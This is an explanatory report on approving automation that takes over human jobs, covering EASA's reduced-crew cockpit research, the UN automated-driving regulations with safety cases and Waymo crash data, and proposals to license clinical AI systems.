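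In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Pilots also reported being bored. Their workload was comfortable or lower, so a test that measured only workload could have made the arrangement look safe.

People think less clearly just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia, which earlier research suggests can last up to 35 minutes. One answer is to keep the newly woken pilot away from the controls for a fixed time, but most crews in the experiments found that rule hard to follow. Some emergencies would not allow any delay. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

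Two pilots constantly cross-check each other's decisions. In one experiment, a pilot handling a medical emergency in the cabin alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake was discovered only after the other pilot returned. This is a single case, and two pilots sometimes make the same mistake. Still, the researchers found no technology or procedure that could replace the second pilot's check across all the decisions a crew makes.

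Toilet breaks were also a problem. The lone pilot would have to stay belted in for two to two and a half hours, while healthy pilots take a break about every two hours on average. An assessment of flying functions would probably not include this problem, though it could leave the aircraft with nobody fit to fly.

Flying a whole journey with one pilot raises harder problems, and solving them is much more than half the work of removing both pilots. The single-pilot report concludes that the aircraft would need to be able to fly autonomously if it lost its only pilot, including choosing an airport and landing there. The pilot would then mostly monitor the system and step in for unforeseen decisions, the kind of leftover job Bainbridge warned about. Someone on the ground could help instead, but might be watching several flights and would depend on a secure and reliable data link.

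### What the study did and did not establish

In June 2025, the researchers concluded that extended minimum-crew operations could not currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots. EASA words the finding more narrowly, saying that, with "current cockpit design" as the reference, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" within the limits of the research. For single-pilot operations, the researchers listed significant problems that would have to be solved first.

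This does not show that smaller crews are unsafe. Manufacturers gave the researchers no details of several systems they planned to install, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. Some of the results were also reassuring. For instance, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting, though this is weak evidence because the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The negative results have limits too. Crews found it hard to work together again after an interrupted rest, but the experimenters had given them no procedure for briefing each other.

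The researchers also wrote little about possible benefits. EASA's concept requires equivalent safety overall, but they mostly looked for it in each scenario. A smaller crew might handle a fuel leak worse but land better, if both pilots were more rested by then. The study could not determine whether they would be. European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and the researchers describe several of the new risks as similar to those of such a nap.

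Some of the evidence counts against smaller crews in today's cockpits. Pilots became very tired, existing sensors were worse than a colleague at detecting incapacitation, and nothing fully replaced the second pilot's checks. The study leaves open whether smaller crews could work in cockpits not yet built.

An equivalence standard puts the burden of proof on the applicant, so an authority can refuse permission either because evidence is missing or because the evidence points to a danger. It should tell the applicant which reason applies, since another test may be enough to supply missing evidence, but a danger means the applicant has to change the design. A regulator assessing the night pharmacist's replacement could record the reason for each cell of the table.

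Pilots and manufacturers can both find support in the results. The American pilots' union ALPA argued against single-pilot flying in a 2019 white paper, and pilots in the European survey worried that the workload would become unsustainable for one person during landings and emergencies. The finding supports keeping two pilots in today's airliners, but not the claim that two will always be necessary. Manufacturers have argued that cockpits already have enough automation for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise. They can fairly object that the study did not test the aircraft they intend to build, though they could have shared more about it. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus had set out aims that included detecting drowsiness, reducing the risk of error and allowing a safe toilet break, but the researchers received no details of how manufacturers would achieve them.

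The dispute limited how openly the study could proceed. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Rouwhorst and Ferraiuolo, 2025) describes the topic as very sensitive, especially for professional associations and unions. The project consulted Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and pilots' associations, but EASA asked it to stop promoting its website and decided it should not appear at public events. Regulators who assess other occupations can expect similar pressure, because the people who know most about a job may also be at risk of losing it.

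EASA has since turned to a "Smart Cockpit", with tools that reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness. It wants evidence from normal two-pilot flights that these tools improve safety before it considers smaller crews again. This order is sensible because a missed warning does little harm while a second pilot is there to notice the problem. However, tests with two pilots will not show how a pilot would behave after two hours alone.

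### EASA's rules for AI

EASA is writing its rules for AI separately from its work on crew size. Its scheme sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person. EASA describes Level 2 as people and AI working as a team, where the system may make decisions automatically under human oversight. Level 3 is advanced automation, which needs less human involvement or none.

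In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and addresses AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It applies to systems that learn from data. Ordinary development assurance does not suit these systems well, because engineers cannot trace each learned behaviour back to a written requirement. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

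The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' union group quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such uses if people cannot understand or track how the systems reach decisions. It adds that calling a system AI does not justify a lower level of control.

In September 2026, EASA presented the proposal and a proposed third issue of the concept paper behind its AI guidance to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors (EASA, 2026). Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* describes advanced automation as still a subject for exploration in the current phase of EASA's plan, which runs from 2024 to 2027.

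An AI system that replaced the second pilot would be hard to assign to a single level. For most of a flight it could count as Level 2, since the remaining pilot would oversee its decisions. If that pilot collapsed, nobody on board would be overseeing the system, and it would have to make the command decisions itself.

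## Approving automated driving as a whole task

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so road regulators have had to decide how to approve a system without a human backup, a decision aviation authorities could postpone. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on vehicle standards, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules apply to systems that do all the driving, including those with no human standing by. They are the most developed product-approval rules for a task that people do continuously.

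### One set of requirements under two treaties

The World Forum adopted the rules in two versions because countries approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement that covers the EU, Japan and South Korea, among others. Under that agreement, a vehicle needs type approval before anyone can sell it, and other members then accept that approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes it as a harmonised standard that binds a country only once that country writes it into its own law. American and Canadian manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the same requirements could apply there without an official approving the system first.

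The global regulation entered the UN's registry on 24 June, with the United States, China and the EU voting for it, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The United Nations (2026) sent governments formal notice of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members do so, the regulation takes effect around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would take effect about a month after 24 June, which was too early for Regulation No. 185.

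The United States may never adopt the text, because federal law requires its vehicle standards to be specific and objective. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the country almost certainly won't copy these rules into its own. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, is collecting comments on voluntary guidance until July 2027.

### What the manufacturer has to show

The rules treat driving as one task, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines as "the real-time operational and tactical functions required to operate the vehicle". Steering and braking are operational functions. Tactical functions include deciding whether to overtake a cyclist now or wait for a wider stretch of road. An authority therefore assesses lane keeping and pedestrian detection together, as parts of the whole task. It also assesses decisions such as how hard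 to brake when a dog runs out and a lorry is close behind.

The manufacturer declares the operating conditions, such as the area, types of road, speeds, weather and light. Some systems need a person who can take over on request, and others don't. If a system can't continue and nobody takes over, it must bring the car to a "mitigated risk condition", for example by stopping on the hard shoulder.

Before approval, auditors examine the manufacturer's safety management system, which is how the company finds hazards, assigns responsibility for them, controls changes and learns from incidents. The obligations extend to suppliers and last as long as the vehicles are in use. This approach resembles development assurance for aircraft software and has the same limitation.

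The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from the broad claim that the system poses no unreasonable risk within its operating conditions, and breaks this into smaller claims that somebody can check. For a company that wants to run driverless taxis in a city at night, one of the smaller claims might be that the cars will not hit pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans. The company could support this by arguing that it knows how such accidents happen, that its cars slow down enough near parked vans to stop in time, and that they still do so in rain or with a dirty sensor. Its evidence might be street recordings, 50,000 simulated encounters, 300 track tests with dummies and several months of supervised driving.

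An assessor would look for the weakest part of the company's evidence. The company might have made all its recordings in summer, when few pedestrians wear dark coats. Or the simulator might make pedestrians easier to see than they would be to a real camera on a wet night, in which case all 50,000 runs contain the same mistake. This is why the rules require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. Track tests can test whether the simulator matches reality, and road tests can reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate.

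The accompanying draft guidance deals with how much testing is enough. The European Commission proposed judging coverage by the driving environment, the skills tested, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, and acknowledged that none of these is sufficient alone. Authorities may also run confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), another proposal would let them choose scenarios inside the declared operating conditions, at their edge or beyond them. A car approved only for dry roads might then have to show what it does when snow starts to fall. If the system contributed to a collision during testing, the manufacturer would have to find the cause and show that it has dealt with the problem.

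Once the cars are on the road, they must record safety data, and the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required and submit performance figures every year. It must also be possible to disable the system remotely. Sandhu and colleagues note that the rules assume the software will not change its driving by learning inside the vehicle, so the car keeps using the system that the authority assessed until the manufacturer updates it.

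The reporting rules have a gap that matters for taxis. SAE International, an engineering standards body, pointed out in April 2026 that manufacturers need not report a car that completes its stop in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In July the experts postponed work on stopping places that contribute to a collision. The Waymo cars that sat in San Francisco's intersections during the power cut had stopped in a poor place.

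### Who is the competent and careful driver?

A system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This equivalence standard compares the system to an ideal driver, whereas the European study of smaller flight crews compared one pilot with the two who fly today.

Drivers who are sober, rested and attentive can crash far less often than the average driver. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes because they are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and that everyone drives the same distance. The other nine-tenths then crash at 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56%, of the average rate. A system that crashed 30% less often than average would improve road safety if it replaced drivers at random, but it would still crash more often than most drivers.

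British law reformers considered several standards before the UK adopted a similar phrase in its Automated Vehicles Act. The Scottish Law Commission lists three that the reformers put to consultees: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Some consultees thought all three were too low.

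A regulator can turn the ideal driver into numbers. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for cars that keep their lane automatically, includes two model drivers. When another car cuts in, one of them takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds more to brake fully, at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If the other car is travelling 10 metres per second slower, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before this driver brakes and by about 9.5 metres more before the speeds match:

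10 × (0.4 + 0.75) + 9.5 = 21 metres

A system has therefore done worse than the model driver if it hits a car that cuts in 30 metres ahead, but it might be excused if the car cuts in 15 metres ahead. Even then, a careful person might have seen the car drifting towards the lane and slowed down earlier, which a model of reaction times leaves out.

The new rules let each manufacturer propose the benchmark that its own system has to meet. Draft guidance from July 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept and asks each manufacturer to explain how it applies the concept, taking national differences into account. The manufacturer may use a reference driver, a list of good driving behaviours or a combination, and the guidance doesn't presume that any of these is better. Under type approval, an authority can reject the proposed benchmark, but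 where manufacturers self-certify, no one has to examine it before the cars go on sale.

Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria that both the manufacturer and the agency can apply. Members of the British public had similar concerns in workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). They wanted government to set the benchmark and an independent body to check it, and they distrusted information directly from manufacturers.

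Participants found the phrase "competent and careful driver" ambiguous, but broadly accepted it once they understood that it meant better than average. They described such a driver mostly by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and rarely mentioned casualty statistics. People in rural areas thought of poor visibility and speed, while city dwellers thought of pedestrians. When researchers showed them accidents, participants often assumed a competent and careful driver would have avoided them. Because some crashes are unavoidable, a regulator who applied that standard literally would never approve an automated vehicle.

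### Why the rules have few pass marks

The World Forum's experts knowingly left a lot to judgement. In March 2026 their Japanese co-chair explained that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

The rules cover cars, buses and lorries, and one fixed test would hardly suit both a shuttle on a university campus and a lorry on a motorway. Developers could also tune a system to a published test without making it safer elsewhere. Nobody can list everything that might happen in a street, whereas engineers can name the ways an aircraft system might fail. The experts could not agree on who counts as a road user. The group Sentient Futures proposed including animals, and some experts asked whether a car would then have to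 respond to insects.

Because the rules are flexible, two authorities might accept quite different arguments. Members of the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer could take a weak safety case to a lenient authority and then sell the car elsewhere. In October 2026 governments began a series of workshops meant to make authorities apply the rules uniformly. That month the UK also pointed out that some requirements had no provision for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). In the draft guidance on testing how a system hands over or stops, the European Commission had proposed removing references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. The manufacturer would instead justify the number of scenarios.

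The value of a safety case depends on the person who tries to find fault with it. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the company alone decides that its system is safe. The organisation also wants enforceable standards alongside the safety case, and in its 2024 survey 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles. A few such tests would make a sensible minimum because a company would find it hard to explain away a failure, although passing them would not show that a system drives well.

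Assessors may find newer systems harder to examine. Japan has asked the experts to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. These can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but investigators may be unable to reproduce a mistake or find its cause. A manufacturer that can't explain a test collision will struggle to show that it has fixed the problem.

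### Evidence from driverless fleets

Driverless taxis have now driven far enough for their crash records to supplement these arguments. Waymo's researchers have published one of the most detailed analyses. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers driving without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for where Waymo's cars drove and for injuries that the police never recorded.

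| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with the human benchmark |
|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections, with any injury | 96% lower |
| With pedestrians, with any injury | 92% lower |
| With cyclists, with any injury | 82% lower |
| With motorcyclists, with any injury | 82% lower |
| All types, with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% lower |

The last figure is uncertain because such crashes are rare, and the true reduction could plausibly lie anywhere between 39% and 99%.

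Insurance claims support the same conclusion and are better evidence about fault, because liability insurers pay when their customer is responsible. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, counted two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. Human drivers would be expected to have about 26 over the same distance. Waymo's rate was also 90% lower than the rate for people driving recent models, so newer cars don't account for the difference.

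Waymo employees wrote or helped write both studies, and the choice of benchmark affects the result. For example, if the researchers overestimated how many human injury crashes go unrecorded, Waymo would look better than it should. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which lets outsiders check part of the work. Outsiders also need to know how far the cars drove. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage because crash counts mean little without it.

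Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a frequent critic of the industry's safety claims, has argued that fleets have driven too little to show that they cause fewer deaths. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so Waymo's 56.7 million miles alone provide almost no evidence about deaths. The research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that proof could take hundreds of millions of miles. The figures are also nearly two years old and cover one company's software in four cities, so they don't show that a competitor's cars are safe, or that Waymo's would be safe on icy roads.

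Neither study compared Waymo with a competent and careful driver, because the human benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers. A reduction of 80% or 90% would still be larger than that of the careful drivers in the invented example above, who crashed 44% less often than average. The two studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than people do on the same streets, and better evidence than most safety cases could include before launch.

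Automated cars can have low crash rates and still drive badly. In late 2025 the school district in Austin reported around twenty cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software. A careful driver stops for a school bus even when no child is about to cross, and a regulator who looked only at injuries would have missed the problem. The participants in the British workshops had reason to describe good driving in terms of behaviour, and an authority needs evidence of that behaviour as well as crash data.

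### The driver's other duties

The driving task leaves out much of what a professional driver does. Even choosing the destination and route falls outside it, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an account of the rules by the security company AUTOCRYPT. If a passenger on a city bus collapses, the driving system can pull over safely, but an approval for driving does not establish that anything on the bus will detect the collapse, call an ambulance or change the destination to a hospital.

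Some of these duties are legal. In Britain, bus drivers must take reasonable precautions for the safety of passengers getting on and off, and drivers of designated taxis must give wheelchair users reasonable help. After a crash that injures someone, the driver must stop and give their name and address to anyone with good reason to ask. Other duties come from custom or decency. Bus drivers separate quarrelling teenagers, wait for someone running with a pushchair and check for sleeping passengers at the end of the line.

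The experts know that the rules stop short of this. Their list for a second phase, with proposals due by January 2029, includes non-driving tasks and help from remote staff. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also records a British paper from September 2026 that raises the question of what obligations remain after a collision or fault has stopped a car. The European Commission wants to divide duties between the manufacturer and the operator, and to require a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. Until governments agree on such changes, much of this work will fall to operators and local rules.

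People outside the car may already take part in the driving. A system must have a way to respond when a police officer tells it to pull over or avoid a road, but draft guidance would let the manufacturer do this by relying on remote staff or letting the officer drive. Remote staff can also give the system information while it keeps driving. The UK has suggested considering new requirements for what a car should do when that help doesn't arrive. An assessor should ask how many cars each remote worker looks after, since a power cut could leave all those cars needing help at once.

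How much of a role the approval covers depends on how the vehicle is used. For a commuter in a self-driving car, it covers nearly the whole job, because the commuter is still there to help an injured cyclist or deal with a flat tyre. A taxi driver also has to help passengers with wheelchairs and deal with those who refuse to get out, and a bus driver may be responsible for forty passengers at once.

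The UN rules go well beyond approving separate functions, because they require a system to handle competing demands in traffic, under declared conditions, for as long as it drives. In the terms of the hospital's table, they approve one large and difficult duty across many columns, but the bus driver's table also has rows for other duties. A city that wanted to replace its bus drivers would also have to establish who would take on those other duties and whether those people could reach the bus in time.

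## Professional licensing and the proposals to extend it to AI

Trainee bus drivers have to pass theory and driving tests, but nobody tests them on most of their other duties, such as dealing with a quarrel between teenagers or noticing a passenger asleep on the back seat. The authorities assume that an adult who can drive a bus safely will cope with these. Professional licensing boards make the same kind of inference when they test a small part of what a doctor, nurse or pharmacist does and trust the person with the rest.

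Since 2022, doctors, lawyers and policy groups have proposed several ways to license clinical AI. Each part of human licensing assumes something about the candidate. If that assumption doesn't hold for software, a regulator who copies that part will have to test for whatever is missing.

### Education and exams

To practise without supervision, an American doctor has to graduate from medical school, pass the three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and complete supervised hospital training (residency). The exam tests a sample of medical knowledge and reasoning. Only medical students and graduates may sit it, so teachers have usually watched the candidates examine patients, deliver bad news and admit mistakes. The exam can therefore leave out much of what a doctor must be able to do. For example, a candidate who correctly answers a question about a dangerous potassium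 level has almost certainly also learnt to check that the blood sample came from the right patient.

A table in a 2025 article by Bressman and colleagues, reprinted by Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, matches parts of clinical licensing to AI counterparts. An AI system would take national board exams in predefined competences, but nothing in the table corresponds to the accredited degree. No one yet inspects the training of language models the way authorities inspect medical schools.

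Examiners often set the pass mark with the Angoff method, named after the psychologist William Angoff. A panel of practitioners imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to practise. Each panellist estimates the chance that this borderline candidate would answer each question correctly, and the panel averages the estimates. Suppose a paper has five questions and the averages are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The pass mark is their sum:

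0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 3.4 out of 5, or 68%

Panellists can make these estimates because they have worked with many good and bad new doctors. They have no comparable experience with borderline AI systems. A weak new doctor usually knows the common diseases and misses the rare ones, while a language model might recognise a disease that affects one person in a million and then confuse two patients with the same surname.

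In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (JAMA, April 2026), Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel avoid this problem by comparing the AI system with human candidates. Bergman told Penn LDI that the system should score at or above the median of recent test-takers on all three USMLE steps and on any relevant specialty exams. This is much stricter than the usual pass mark, because most people who score below the median still pass. The exam's owners have reported only pass or fail for the first step since 2022, so they would have to disclose its median.

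Requiring AI systems to pass the licensing exams people take would exclude few current systems. In 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2 correctly answered 86.5% of a set of questions styled on the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), while a person needed about 60% to pass the real exam. An exam that nearly every system passes can reject a very bad one but cannot help a regulator choose among the others.

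### Supervised practice

During residency, supervisors can observe what an exam can't test, such as whether a doctor stays careful at the end of a long night. They also have to decide when to leave a trainee alone with a patient, and lists of competences gave them little help. *Entrustability of Professional Activities and Competency-Based Training* (ten Cate, 2005) proposed that supervisors make this decision separately for each entrustable professional activity, a unit of work that they can hand over once a trainee has shown the ability to do it unsupervised.

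Handing over patients at the end of a shift is one example. It takes knowledge, tact and a sense of what the next doctor needs to hear, and the supervisor judges the activity as a whole instead of marking each of these separately. Supervisors extend trust in five steps: the trainee watches, then acts with the supervisor in the room, then acts with the supervisor nearby, then works alone, and finally supervises others. In 2014 the Association of American Medical Colleges listed 13 activities that new graduates should be able to perform on their first day of residency with a supervisor nearby. One is recognising a patient who needs urgent care and starting to treat them.

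An entrustable activity is bigger than a function and smaller than a role, so it may be a good unit for approving AI. The rows of the night pharmacist's table, such as challenging prescribers, are about the right size. However, supervisors also base their trust on honesty, reliability and a willingness to ask for help, which they infer from months of working with someone. If a person has given 50 honest handovers, that is good evidence that the next will be honest too, but nobody knows how far the same inference holds for a given AI system, and it may differ between systems.

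Bressman and colleagues propose that AI systems complete a "residency" in nationally accredited implementation centres, which would be health systems with expertise in AI. Bergman proposes that the system treat a set number of patients in the clinic where it will work, while clinicians review its cases.

Both plans assume that the supervisor's judgement is better than the trainee's. Emanuel now expects this to stop being true. In an August 2026 article, he and other colleagues argue that having doctors check AI will probably make care worse once AI alone is better than doctors at the task (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). Emanuel gives the example of a system that is right 99.9% of the time. In 10,000 cases, it makes ten mistakes. A doctor who catches all ten but wrongly overrules one correct answer in a hundred adds about 100 new ones. Even a doctor who catches every mistake improves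 the results only if they wrongly overrule fewer than about one correct answer in a thousand.

The cardiologist Eric Topol replied that the superiority of AI remains unproven because the studies behind the claim did not involve real care. Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing with real patients. Two of his co-authors, the investor Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, who runs a virtual clinic, have business interests in AI. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, although a doctor who orders 100 unnecessary blood tests but prevents ten deaths has done well. Still, the implementation centres should compare a system's decisions with what later happened to the patients, since a supervisor who disagrees with the system may be wrong.

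### Scope of practice and local privileges

A licence has a scope of practice, which sets out the services its holder may provide, to whom, and with how much supervision. Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, may prescribe drugs independently in some American states but need an agreement with a doctor in others. Legislators can write these limits loosely because they expect nurse practitioners to notice when a patient's cough has become something they should refer.

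Bressman and colleagues would have an AI system's licence specify the approved functions, the kinds of patient and the degree of autonomy. Such a licence could easily become another set of separate approvals unless somebody also examines how the system moves between functions and whether it recognises a case outside its scope.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, divide the permissions more finely, assigning each combination of task and action to one of five levels, from providing information to managing care adaptively. The important boundary for replacing a person is between levels A2 and A3. At A2 the system prepares an order and a person authorises it for that patient, while at A3 the system may carry it out without anyone approving the case. A hospital might allow A3 for repeating a blood test and only A2 for changing a dose. Each permission would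 need a safety case specific to the place of use, and the hospital would withdraw the permission if the conditions supporting it no longer held. Liu and Liu stress that the lower levels may remain appropriate, and that nobody has yet tested whether different assessors would classify the same system the same way.

A surgeon's licence allows her to operate, but each hospital also grants her privileges for particular procedures, reviews her results and can suspend the privileges. This works partly because a surgeon who is good in one hospital is usually good in the next. Software may perform less consistently from one hospital to another. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of a product from the records company Epic on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The product missed two-thirds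 of the patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Bergman cites this product as the reason hospitals should measure an AI system's results on their own patients. In Bressman's scheme, a hospital's AI committee would do this and could switch the system off.

### Continuing checks and discipline

Licensed doctors have to keep studying, and the boards that certify specialists retest them periodically. Years can pass between tests because people forget slowly and rarely change character overnight. Bressman and colleagues propose rerunning an AI system's exams every year with updated questions and having a board review its clinical results. But a developer can replace a model in an afternoon, so an annual exam is little evidence about the system in use unless the licence covers only one version.

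When patients complain about a doctor, a state board can question her, order retraining, or suspend or revoke her licence. The threat of losing their careers probably also deters doctors from some misconduct that a board would never have discovered. For AI, Bressman and colleagues propose a digital board that could put a system on probation, demand a patch or extra safeguards, or revoke its licence, and that would keep a public database of disciplined models. These powers would be useful for repairing or removing a bad system, but they would have to deter the company rather than the system itself. The regulator might also hesitate to suspend a model that works in 500 clinics because, unlike suspending one doctor, this would leave all of them short-staffed at once.

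### What licensing predicts in people

Researchers have tested whether exam scores predict how doctors later perform. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities* (Tamblyn et al., 2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took a Canadian exam in which actors play patients. Over the next two to twelve years, regulators upheld at least one complaint against 17% of them. A communication score two standard deviations lower was associated with a 38% higher rate of upheld complaints.

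The USMLE no longer includes an exam with actors playing patients. Its owners suspended that exam in 2020 and abandoned it in 2021. An AI system could therefore score above the median on every step without having to talk to a patient.

Written exam scores are also associated with patient outcomes. *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates* (Norcini et al., 2014) examined about 61,000 hospital stays for heart attacks and heart failure in Pennsylvania. An extra 20 points on the second USMLE step, roughly one standard deviation, was associated with a 4% lower risk of death. If 10% of one doctor's patients died, about 9.6% would die under a colleague who scored 20 points higher. The difference is small, though worthwhile over thousands of patients, and it could partly reflect other differences between the doctors.

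The economist Morris Kleiner doubts that licensing as a whole does much for quality. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from American states with strict and lenient rules for dentists. Dental prices were higher in the strict states, but recruits from those states had no healthier teeth. Licensing seems to have helped more when dangerous, untrained practice was common. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson and colleagues, 2020) found that early American midwife licensing laws reduced mothers' deaths by around 7%.

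Medical AI may now be closer to early midwifery than to modern dentistry, since anyone with chest pain can consult an unlicensed chatbot. Licensing could do some good by screening out the worst systems, but Kleiner's results are a reason to doubt that ever stricter entry requirements would keep helping.

### Why scores may not carry over to AI

The Canadian and Pennsylvanian doctors had all completed medical school and residency, and those with higher exam scores tended to practice somewhat better. The studies do not show whether scores would also predict practice for candidates who had the knowledge without that training, because no such candidates existed.

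One trial shows how large the gap can be between how well models do alone and how well people do with their help. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions drawn from ten medical situations. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would. The researchers also gave the descriptions directly to the models.

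| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models working alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Participants often left out details the models needed, and they did not always recognise the models' correct suggestions. Doctors learn to deal with both problems by asking further questions and checking that the patient has understood. Neither the models' scores on exam questions nor their conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

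The three models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable and may ask better questions. The participants were also not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully. The trial is therefore poor evidence of how well AI talks to patients in late 2026, but it is more useful for designing exams because it showed that a system can know the answer and still fail to help. Any exam for an AI system that will deal with the public should include members of the public.

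It would also be hard to repeat Norcini's study for AI. He and his colleagues had about 2,500 doctors with different scores, whereas a regulator might have a dozen licensed systems. Putting one system in a thousand clinics would reveal a lot about that system but give the regulator only one exam score to compare with patients' outcomes. For the foreseeable future, supervised practice will have to provide most of the evidence that licensing boards now get from exams and education.

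### Nurse practitioners as a precedent

*The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* (Morrell, Shachar and Weiss, 2022) proposed nurse practitioners as a model for regulating AI. Nurse practitioners were a new kind of practitioner in the 1960s, when the first of them trained to extend the work of doctors, and they gained independence gradually as training, certification and state law developed. Carmel Shachar later helped write the Bressman proposal.

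According to *The Rise of the Nurse Practitioner*, by the investment firm Oak HC/FT, the United States now has 461,000 nurse practitioners, but they were relatively rare until the 1990s. To become common, they needed state laws, favourable court rulings, payment from insurers, published evidence and national bodies to run certification. *Primary Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners or Physicians* (Mundinger et al., 2000) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,316 patients to one or the other and found no significant difference in their health after six months. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner et al., 2016) found that giving nurse practitioners more independence lowered the price of a child's check-up by between 3% and 16%, with no sign of harm in infant deaths or malpractice premiums.

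So regulators can widen a scope of practice over doctors' objections without patients suffering. The history is less reassuring about doing this quickly, because nurse practitioners had decades to build their record and were already nurses. A trial of nurse practitioners also remains useful for years because next year's graduates will have much the same training, whereas the results of an AI trial apply to every copy of that version but perhaps not to its successor.

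### Proposals from medical researchers

Bressman and colleagues chose licensing partly because several companies may be responsible for a single product. One might build the underlying model, another adapt it for medicine, and others add plug-ins, so it is unclear which company a device regulator should hold responsible. Ideally, a new federal digital licensing board would run their system. The FDA could still assess products before they go on the market, so that developers would not need to apply to 50 states, and state medical boards could handle oversight and discipline.

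In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the same journal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call this a "clever thought experiment" and welcome its flexibility. They think existing rules can handle single-purpose tools. For broader systems, they point out that someone would still have to assess a model's potential for harm before release, that responsibility for its decisions remains unsettled, and that medical boards may not be able to acquire the necessary expertise. Keeping the FDA's assessment addresses their point about release. The proposal doesn't resolve the problem of expertise, since a board used to questioning surgeons would have to hire people who can examine software.

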